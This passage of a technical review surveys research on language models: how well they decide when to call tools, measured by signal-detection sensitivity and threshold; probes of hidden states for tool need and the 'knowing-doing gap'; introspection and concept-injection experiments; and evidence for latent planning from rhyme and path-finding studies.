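c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case, and c is the threshold for acting. A positive c means the model tends not to act, and a negative c means it acts too readily.

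Suppose a reluctant model makes 40 percent of the tool calls it should and calls a tool in 4 percent of the cases where it shouldn't. The z values are −0.25 and −1.75, so d′ is 1.5 and c is 1. An eager model makes 96 percent of the calls it should but calls a tool in 60 percent of the cases where it shouldn't. Its z values are 1.75 and 0.25, so d′ is also 1.5, but c is −1. If half the cases need a tool, both models decide correctly 68 percent of the time. Each would reach 77 percent with a threshold of zero, which would require the reluctant model to call tools more often and the eager model to call them less often.

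In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, a test of whether to call a tool. The two models had nearly equal accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, giving equal weight to cases that need a tool and cases that don't) but very different thresholds (0.76 and −0.64).

The threshold c depends on the mix of examples in each test, so Dong and colleagues built a test with a fixed scale of evidence. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise, so a model has to consider the situation as well as what the tool does. The evidence score is how far the situation is from normal before the tool is used, minus how far it is afterwards. If a room is two steps too dry, a humidifier that raises the humidity by two steps scores 2 − 0 = 2, and the right answer is yes. If the room is three steps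 too wet, the same humidifier scores 3 − 5 = −2, and the right answer is no.

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − τ)))

where E is the evidence score, a is the model's sensitivity and τ is the score at which it says yes half the time. They tested 44 open models. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. The threshold was harder to predict, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of zero (2.18 and −1.10).

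Most models were reluctant to approve actions. Of the 21 whose threshold the researchers could measure well when the models answered without written reasoning, 18 had a positive threshold, and the typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions. Some of this reluctance is a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant acting, the reluctance largely disappeared in four of the 16 models tested, but the other 12 remained reluctant. These results need not conflict with the evidence that models overuse tools, because the model in this test gives an opinion about a humidifier, and thresholds in this test did not consistently predict thresholds in others.

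Dong and colleagues then shifted the threshold by steering with a direction taken from a probe of each model's own yes and no answers. On When2Call, this made all five models they tested more ready to act. Mistral's call rate rose from 37 to 55 percent, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Sensitivity stayed within 25 percent of its original value, but they had required this when choosing the steering strength. The effect was also not always specific to this direction. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting and only four passed both control tests.

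The researchers found firmer evidence by training four models to imitate their own steered copies. This training moved the models' thresholds towards acting and did not significantly change sensitivity in any of them. The shift carried over to six other tests, including two without yes-or-no answers. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and usually fell where it had been too eager. Training on the right answers raised sensitivity, but only on the humidifier-style questions.

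This distinction helps explain what happened when Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive. A warning that mainly raises the threshold for calling a tool will remove needed calls along with needless ones, because it doesn't help the model tell them apart.

Models that were more sensitive on the physical questions also tended to be more sensitive on three of the four outside tests, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70, but on When2Tool the correlation was only 0.02. The physical questions ask whether a situation calls for an action, whereas When2Tool asks whether the model itself would need a tool, which requires some knowledge of its own limits. A model might be good at the first judgment and poor at the second. With only 18 models, though, the true correlation for When2Tool could lie anywhere from −0.50 to 0.57, so this result doesn't settle whether the two abilities are related.

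### Choosing among tools

A model that needs a tool can still choose the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues tested models on requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. The leading models correctly made no call in 80.2 percent of cases, and open models in 62.5 percent. Li and colleagues found that adding distractor tools made models less likely to identify the right tools and less likely to use them. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports that repeated calls fell from 13.5 to 1.0 percent after models that work with images were trained to avoid them, but choosing the wrong tool remained the most common fault in every model.

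In *OverAct* (2026), people reviewed tool calls that went beyond the minimum a request needed. They judged 71.2 percent of these calls unwanted and 11.8 percent welcome, and they objected least when the request was vague.

A task may also have more than one right set of tools. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared three recent OpenAI models on 151 tasks that all three had solved. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.83 more Python calls per task than GPT-6.1 Terra and 1.51 fewer calls to read documents. A test that compares a model's calls with one reference list, as Li and colleagues' does, could mark a good solution as a mistake.

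## Measurements inside the network: signs of doubt and of tool need

A model that misjudges whether it needs a tool can behave just like one that judges correctly but ignores its judgment, so the explanation Zeng and colleagues gave for tool overuse remained unconfirmed. The first model needs better self-assessment, while the second needs to act on the self-assessment it has. To tell the two apart, researchers examine a model's hidden states just before it answers or calls a tool.

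### Two probes for one decision

Cheng and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare when models need a tool with when they call one. They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, running each model ten times on every question without tools and counting a single failure as need. They then gave the model a calculator for arithmetic, or a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether it made a call. Across the four models, tool calls did not match need on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions.

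The call rates below, worked out from the paper's counts, show how little the calls depended on need.

| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | TruthfulQA: called when needed | TruthfulQA: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

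Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator slightly more often on problems it could solve alone.

Some of the mismatches come from the strict definition of need, which becomes stricter with more runs. Using five runs instead of ten lowered the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool from 32.0 to 26.2 percent, and using fifteen raised it to 34.7 percent.

Cheng and colleagues next trained two sets of probes on the hidden states at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. The need probes predicted need, and the action probes predicted whether the model would make a call. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The action probes scored at least 0.4 across large parts of nearly every network. The need probes did so for most models on arithmetic, but in far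 fewer places on TruthfulQA. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 70B, the need probes reached 0.4 at 86 percent of positions on arithmetic and 40 percent on TruthfulQA.

The researchers suggest that a long calculation looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether a model can answer it. This is plausible, but it also means that the arithmetic probe may be detecting the length of the problem.

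The models' own statements were much less informative than the probes of their hidden states. When the models were asked whether a tool was necessary, their yes-or-no replies correlated with need at only 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic and at most 0.19 on TruthfulQA, where Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" every time. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not.

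### Where the errors arise

To locate the failure, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed a tool for each question, what the need probe predicted at the last layer of the last token, and whether the model called a tool. If the probe was right but the action was wrong, they placed the error between recognition and action, and called this a "knowing-doing gap". These cases were by far the largest category of error for both models they traced, on both sets of questions.

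Another of their experiments gives a minimum size for this category. They forced the models to follow the need probe on questions not used to train it, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's error. Even if every one of those errors fell on a question where the model's own choice was also a mismatch, the probe must have been right about the model's other mismatches. The last column gives this minimum, which is valid only if both analyses used the same probe. The column before it shows how many mismatches a model would have had on the full question sets if it had never called a tool.

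| Model and questions | Mismatches, model choosing | Mismatches, probe choosing | Mismatches, never calling | Minimum share of errors made despite a correct probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% | 45% |

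These shares depend heavily on how recognition is measured. On arithmetic, 1,526 of Qwen3-8B's 1,666 mismatches were needless tool calls. A rule that predicted "no tool needed" for every problem would have been right in all of those cases, so the same method would have placed 92 percent of the mismatches between recognition and action, even though the rule recognises nothing. Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic results are more persuasive, because the same rule would have been right in only 22 percent of the mismatches, while the probe was right in at least 61 percent.

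On TruthfulQA, the probe itself was wrong on 16 to 20 percent of the questions, which is not much lower than the error rate for never searching. So part of the failure on factual questions seems to come from a lack of information, or at least of information that a simple probe can find.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the geometry of the two probes. Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The need and action directions were partly aligned in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers of the last token, which determine what the model writes next, they were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B the final similarities were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

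This finding may only reflect the gap between the models' need for tools and their tool calls. Since the calls barely followed need, a probe trained to predict calls would not be expected to resemble one trained to predict need, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

### Stronger signals on artificial tasks

Sun and colleagues found a much clearer signal with their When2Tool tasks. They forced each model to answer once without tools and counted a tool as needed if the model failed. They trained a probe on 900 tasks, using every layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, and tested it on 2,250 other tasks. Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool.

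The scores are not directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used a different measure and a stricter definition of need. But differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast on factual questions. The hard factual tasks in When2Tool concern invented people and events, so a probe can separate them from the easy ones by detecting unfamiliar names. TruthfulQA consists of ordinary questions about the real world, which lack this clue. When Sun and colleagues tried six existing sets of factual questions with Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.84, even when the probe was trained on questions from the same set.

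Task difficulty also explains part of the probes' accuracy. Without tools, the models solved 69 percent of the easy tasks, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones. Based on those averages, difficulty level alone would predict tool need with an AUROC of about 0.74. The probes did better, and still reached 0.83 to 0.96 within each level. However, each level mixes 15 kinds of task, from multiplication to decoding ciphers, so a probe could do well within a level by detecting which kinds a model tends to fail.

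Sun and colleagues tested this partly by training a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without any information about the model's own results. They then let each probe control Qwen3-4B's tool use. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model got 84.8 percent of the tasks right with the need probe and 82.2 percent with the difficulty probe. The small difference may reflect knowledge specific to the model, but the need probe was also trained on more tasks (900, compared with 600 for the difficulty probe). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out surface cues.

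To control tool use, the program read the probe and began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 points. It also worked better than asking the model whether it could do the task without a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 90.4 percent right when the probe decided and 87.1 percent when its own answer did. The hidden states therefore contain information useful for choosing when to call a tool. But an outside program extracted that information and put it into words, so the result doesn't show that the network would otherwise have used it.

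### Probes of agents at work

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, probed GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B at each step of recorded agent tasks, just before the next action. They first passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label these features, which makes it easier to see what a probe relies on.

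| Model | Tool steps the probe missed | False alarms on other steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 267 of 1,027 | 225 of 966 | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 236 of 927 | 284 of 894 | 71.4% |

Probes trained on the unprocessed hidden states were more accurate, at about 82 and 81 percent, so the autoencoder made the signal easier to inspect but lost some of it.

Unlike the probes of Cheng and colleagues, these predict the next action in the dataset at each step. That action is the same for every model, so it doesn't depend on what GPT-OSS or Gemma could have done alone. The strongest features also suggest that the probes rely on the text of the task. For GPT-OSS, these features responded to numbers, mathematical expressions, measurements and formal language.

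When GPT-OSS worked through tasks from the same dataset, it left out 34 percent of the tool calls, and the probe had flagged about 258 of the 343 omissions, or 75 percent. A company could use such a warning, but it is weaker as evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because the probe also flagged 74 percent of all tool steps in the main test. Its prediction seems to depend on the task rather than on anything specific to the steps where GPT-OSS went wrong.

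The probe's advantage also disappeared for Gemma on a second dataset, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Gemma's own choices matched the labels on 87.6 percent of the steps, compared with 77.7 percent for the probe's predictions. Gemma reached this rate by calling a tool on almost every step, including 98.5 percent of the steps that needed none.

Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten most important features for GPT-OSS, which reversed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps. They reran the probe but not the model, so the test shows what the probe depends on. They say that testing whether the features control tool calls would require changing them while the model generates text.

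### Showing models their own activations

In the experiments above, an outside classifier reads the model's hidden states. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can read any of its own hidden states. They borrowed neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

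The researchers chose a direction in the hidden states of a Llama or Qwen model, such as the one that best separated sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They measured how far each sentence moved the hidden states along that direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The prompt then showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its hidden states towards the label while processing it.

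Reporting improved as the number of examples rose. It worked best for the moral direction and less well for directions that had no clear meaning or along which the hidden states varied little. Models could also shift their hidden states, which the researchers measured as

d = (mean position for label 1 − mean position for label 0) / standard deviation

The shifts were large when the model wrote its own sentence and much smaller when the sentence was fixed. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

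Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model given immoral sentences labelled 0 and moral ones labelled 1 can learn to sort sentences by morality without consulting its own hidden states. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the hidden states, but it no longer matched anything a reader could see in the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also chosen directions by how much the hidden states varied along them. On those, a classifier given only the initial representations of the words did at least as well as the model.

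The shuffled version is a hard test, since a model might monitor some directions but not an arbitrary one. Even so, the original success no longer counts as evidence of access to hidden states. The same objection applies to explicit control, because writing a moral sentence on request is an ordinary skill. It applies less directly to implicit control, where the model can't choose the words. But any instruction in a prompt changes the hidden states that follow it, so a small shift in the requested direction could happen without monitoring.

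### Injecting a concept

Another approach is to add something to the hidden states that the text doesn't contain. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models in experiments first released in 2025. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden states after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to the hidden states while the model read the question and replied.

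At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Guessing can't easily explain both results. The model also usually had to say whether it detected something before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

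*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes several controls. Injections did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Injecting random directions worked less well, succeeding in only 9 of 100 trials even at a greater strength. Models with only the first stage of training showed no net success because they gave too many false alarms. The ability also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of positive replies from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injection.

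In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that the word was an accident. They more often accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the hidden states before the word appeared. This result is closer to everyday self-monitoring because it suggests the model compares what it wrote with an earlier internal state.

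Studies of other models have found the same basic result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 4 to 32 percent. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection and no false alarms across varied prompts, and they trace the ability mainly to the later stages of training.

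What the models detect is less clear. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 percent of replies at any layer, and 75 percent of its wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas we would expect them to be related to the injected concept if the model had some access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

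Some of the reports may not be about an injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 percent of its coherent replies to feel that it had hands. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable, Qwen reported injections more often than it made these false claims, so bias doesn't explain all of its reports.

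Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often still reported an injected thought. Even when given "manipulated by the text" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may have been reacting to any irregularity. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, so this may not be true of the models in Lindsey's experiment.

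A general sense that something is wrong could still help a model check its work. But an injected concept is a large, artificial disturbance, and a misremembered dose produces nothing like it because the network recalls the wrong dose as it would any other fact. Concept injection therefore shows that an internal state can influence what a model reports about itself, but not whether models detect their own mistakes this way.

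### From decodable to used

The general doubts about probes also apply to tool need. Researchers could test whether a need probe detects more than the difficulty of the question by using the kind of control that Singh and colleagues used. They would predict need from the text alone, or from another model's hidden states, and measure how much the model's own hidden states add. The most informative questions for this test are those that one model can answer and another can't. On such questions, Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had a slight advantage in predicting correctness for facts, but none for mathematics. This raises some doubt about the evidence for the knowing-doing gap, because Cheng and colleagues found their clearest need signal on arithmetic.

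Testing whether the network uses the information would require intervening on the need direction. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the action direction, to correct the model's wrong decisions about whether to call a tool. This reversed 94.5 to 100 percent of those decisions on arithmetic and 66 to 99 percent on TruthfulQA, so the action direction clearly affects tool calls. They didn't steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what a model recognises. But the test only has to measure how often the model calls tools. If adding the need direction made calls more frequent, and adding random directions of the same size did not, the network would be using something that the need direction carries. If the frequency stayed the same, that would support the claim that the network doesn't use the information.

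Steering alone would not show that the direction represents need, just as Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence without settling what their direction represented. Researchers could also remove the need direction from the hidden states and check whether tool calls then follow need less closely. Qwen3-8B on arithmetic would suit this test because its calls follow need to some extent. If removing the direction made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, since the network may store the same information in more than one place.

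A third kind of intervention would change the model's knowledge while keeping the question the same. If a model can't recall the rate for a certain antibiotic, researchers could train it on that one fact and ask the question again. The wording and general difficulty would be unchanged, so a probe that relies only on those should give the same prediction as before. If the predicted need fell, the probe would be detecting something about the model's own memory. If the model still looked up the rate as often despite that drop, this would be much better evidence than any current study provides of a gap between recognising need and acting on it.

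## Measurements inside the network: planning beyond the next token

A model that looks up a dose before stating one has to act on an answer it hasn't written yet. Some researchers doubt that a system generating one token at a time can look ahead like this. One argument concerns how errors build up during generation, and another concerns what a model can learn from predicting next tokens.

### The compounding-error argument

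LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token answers would be free of errors (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066). If the chance were 0.1 percent, 61 percent of answers would be. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and said on another slide that language models can't plan their answers. He was still calling the models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

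The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and later text cannot correct them.

A constant error rate is unrealistic because many tokens just finish a word or a stock phrase. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore sorts tokens by how much they depend on distant text. If only 25 of the 500 tokens had a 1 percent risk of error and the rest had none, 78 percent of answers would contain no errors.

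LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports. Suppose that 1 percent of all tokens are wrong, but that they all fall in 2 percent of the answers. The other 98 percent of answers are then flawless. Dependence can also do harm. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, so that the failure rate at step t is

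q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the failure rate when every earlier step is right and c is the influence of earlier errors. With q at 1 percent and c at 0.05, the rate reaches 2.5 percent by step 20 and 6.7 percent by step 40. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit the formula to data. This kind of dependence makes flawed answers worse, but it doesn't make flawless ones rarer, because the chance of a flawless answer depends only on the error rate while everything so far is right.

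The most important assumption is that errors can't be corrected. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by using a measure of error in which later tokens can never undo an earlier mistake. That measure suits a reference article, where every sentence must be true, but not a calculation where only the final answer counts. In such a calculation, a model can write down a wrong estimate and then correct it, as a participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out on the forum LessWrong. R1's recovery from most planted errors supports this point.

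Miranda suggests an alternative in which text that goes off track can return. If on-track text goes off track with probability e at each token, and off-track text returns with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e), which has the same form as the limit for repeated revision. With e at 1 percent and r at 5 percent, the chance settles at 83 percent and stays there however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits a model that works with a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, but gives no results.

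Even if all three assumptions held, the calculation would show only that long answers usually contain a mistake, and a system that plans ahead can still make mistakes.

### What training on next tokens may fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, make a separate argument about learning, using a star-shaped graph as their test case. Several arms run from a start node, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing the right arm requires tracing it back from the goal. After that, the model can find each node by looking up a single connection.

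Standard training, known as teacher forcing, shows the model the correct earlier tokens at every position. For a prompt x and a path y, it minimizes

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model can therefore predict nearly the whole path by looking up the connection from the node it has just seen. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that once the model has learned to predict the later nodes this way, too little training signal remains to teach it the first choice.

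According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the experiment, two versions of GPT-2 and a different type of network called Mamba did no better than choosing an arm at random. They failed even with two arms of length five. Bachmann and Nagarajan also started models on a wrong arm to check whether they would follow it anyway, and concluded that the models had learned the shortcut. They then replaced the correct path in the input with uninformative tokens, so that training minimized

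−Σ log p(yₜ | x)

This removes the shortcut, and some models then learned the task, though the method did not work consistently. LeCun's argument can't explain the original failure, because the model goes wrong at the first step, before errors can build up.

Next-token training may still teach a model to look ahead in some cases. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on graphs with two correct paths and one wrong one. With next-token training, the models found a correct path in 92 percent of graphs with four-node paths and 60 percent of graphs with six-node paths. Models trained to predict several tokens at once scored 88 and 85 percent. If the wrong path also leaves the start node, as it does in the paper's example, a model that picked a path at random would succeed two thirds of the time. The 92 percent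 score would then be good evidence of looking ahead, while the 60 percent score is what Bachmann and Nagarajan would predict.

Their argument also applies mainly to the first stage of training. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own tokens and a bad start affects the result. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this may put more pressure on models to plan. A model can also avoid the difficulty by working backwards from the goal, because every step is then a simple lookup. It can do this in written reasoning before it answers.

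### A test for latent planning

Latent planning happens in a model's hidden states, without a written plan. Researchers have often looked for it by training probes to predict later words from earlier hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen explain why successful prediction is not enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

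One definition of planning has two conditions. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

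Testing both conditions means changing the early representation and then checking the later word and the words before it.

### The rhyme experiment

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead by asking it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to work without a plan, writing most of the second line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

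The researchers broke the model's computation down into labelled features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a" had set up a comparison with an animal. Adding a feature for "green" produced a line that ended in "green". The same intervention at other positions did not affect the last word.

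In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line 70 percent of the time with the word the researchers had added. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan.

The result shows that a model can plan ahead even though it generates one token at a time, although the plan covers only one short line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence is a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Several groups have since run similar tests on open models.

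### Information that is present and information that is used

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The continuation rhymes, but the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final word. Two models can therefore produce the same successful behaviour, one by planning and the other by improvising.

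The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. By their criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the other 36 didn't clearly fit either label. In one planned case, the model wrote a comma inside a sorting command because it was going to specify a sorting rule that contained a "1". When they suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

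A disturbance may sometimes count as a plan under their criteria. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, they trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. That word almost certainly comes before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers. A language model's hidden state at one word can't contain information about later words, so the state at "find" could not have held a plan for the formula. Suppressing a feature there may just have disrupted the model's later computation.

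Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of increasing size on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The model has to anticipate the noun to write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters correctly wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time. Suppressing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in mid-sized models that usually got the article wrong.

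The Qwen3 models did less well with couplets. The largest rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then took the second lines written with and without this replacement, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme in both sets. The replacement had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes had not made the new rhyme a better fit.

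Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, most clearly separate the information present in a model from the information it uses. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. In the larger models of all three families they tested, the line break carried more information about the rhyming word than the first word of the new line. They then replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a couplet that called for a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

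| Model | Switched after a change at the rhyme word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The rhyme word is the last word of the first line. Changing its hidden states in effect changes the word that the model has to rhyme with, so a model that uses that word only when it needs a rhyme would also switch rhymes. The line break is a better test of planning, and only Gemma 3 27B used the information stored there. The other models seem to copy the rhyme information to the line break but not use that copy. In Gemma 3 27B, about 90 percent of the effect came from five attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions.

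These percentages come from only five pairs of couplets. They measure only the final rhyme, so even Gemma 3 27B has met only the condition for forward planning in this test.

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found signs of latent planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call it universal. Much of the disagreement comes from where they intervened. They could steer every model by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. Among the models both teams tested, both found a clear effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B.

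There is also some evidence of backward planning. When models had to fill in the missing last word of their second lines without seeing the first line, they restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words in the line had led up to it. But in Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme affected word choice mostly towards the end of the line. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many open models prepare for the next few words, but not that planning is universal, since few are known to settle on a rhyme before starting the line.

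### How far ahead the information reaches

In ordinary text, hidden states contain little information about specific words far ahead. Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

Hidden states carry information about the general subject of upcoming text further ahead than they do about specific tokens. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs. Their better method scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, compared with 0.20 for an unrelated paragraph and 0.82 for one the model wrote with the full context. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the hidden states were roughly as informative as those five tokens.

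Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to reconstruct an outline of the whole reply before the model had written any of it. The outline's subject matched the reply's at least loosely in 61 percent of cases, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details. The matching subject may not reflect a plan, since a model can get it from the user's request. They did not test whether changing most of this information would change what the model wrote about, so the results show more about what information is present than about what the model uses.

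The planning horizon also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the mutual information between a model's processing of the prompt and its state at each later token, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In sentences from an artificial grammar, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt processing held more information about the second step than about the first, as we would expect if the model works backwards from the goal.

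They also looked for information about the correct path that the model did not take. With next-token training, the model's processing of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with this path as with the wrong one on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. With multi-token training, the factors were 6.3 and 1.8. The models therefore kept some information about an alternative, but they may not have compared it with the path they took, since tracing connections back from the goal would pick out both.

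### Latent planning and deliberate planning

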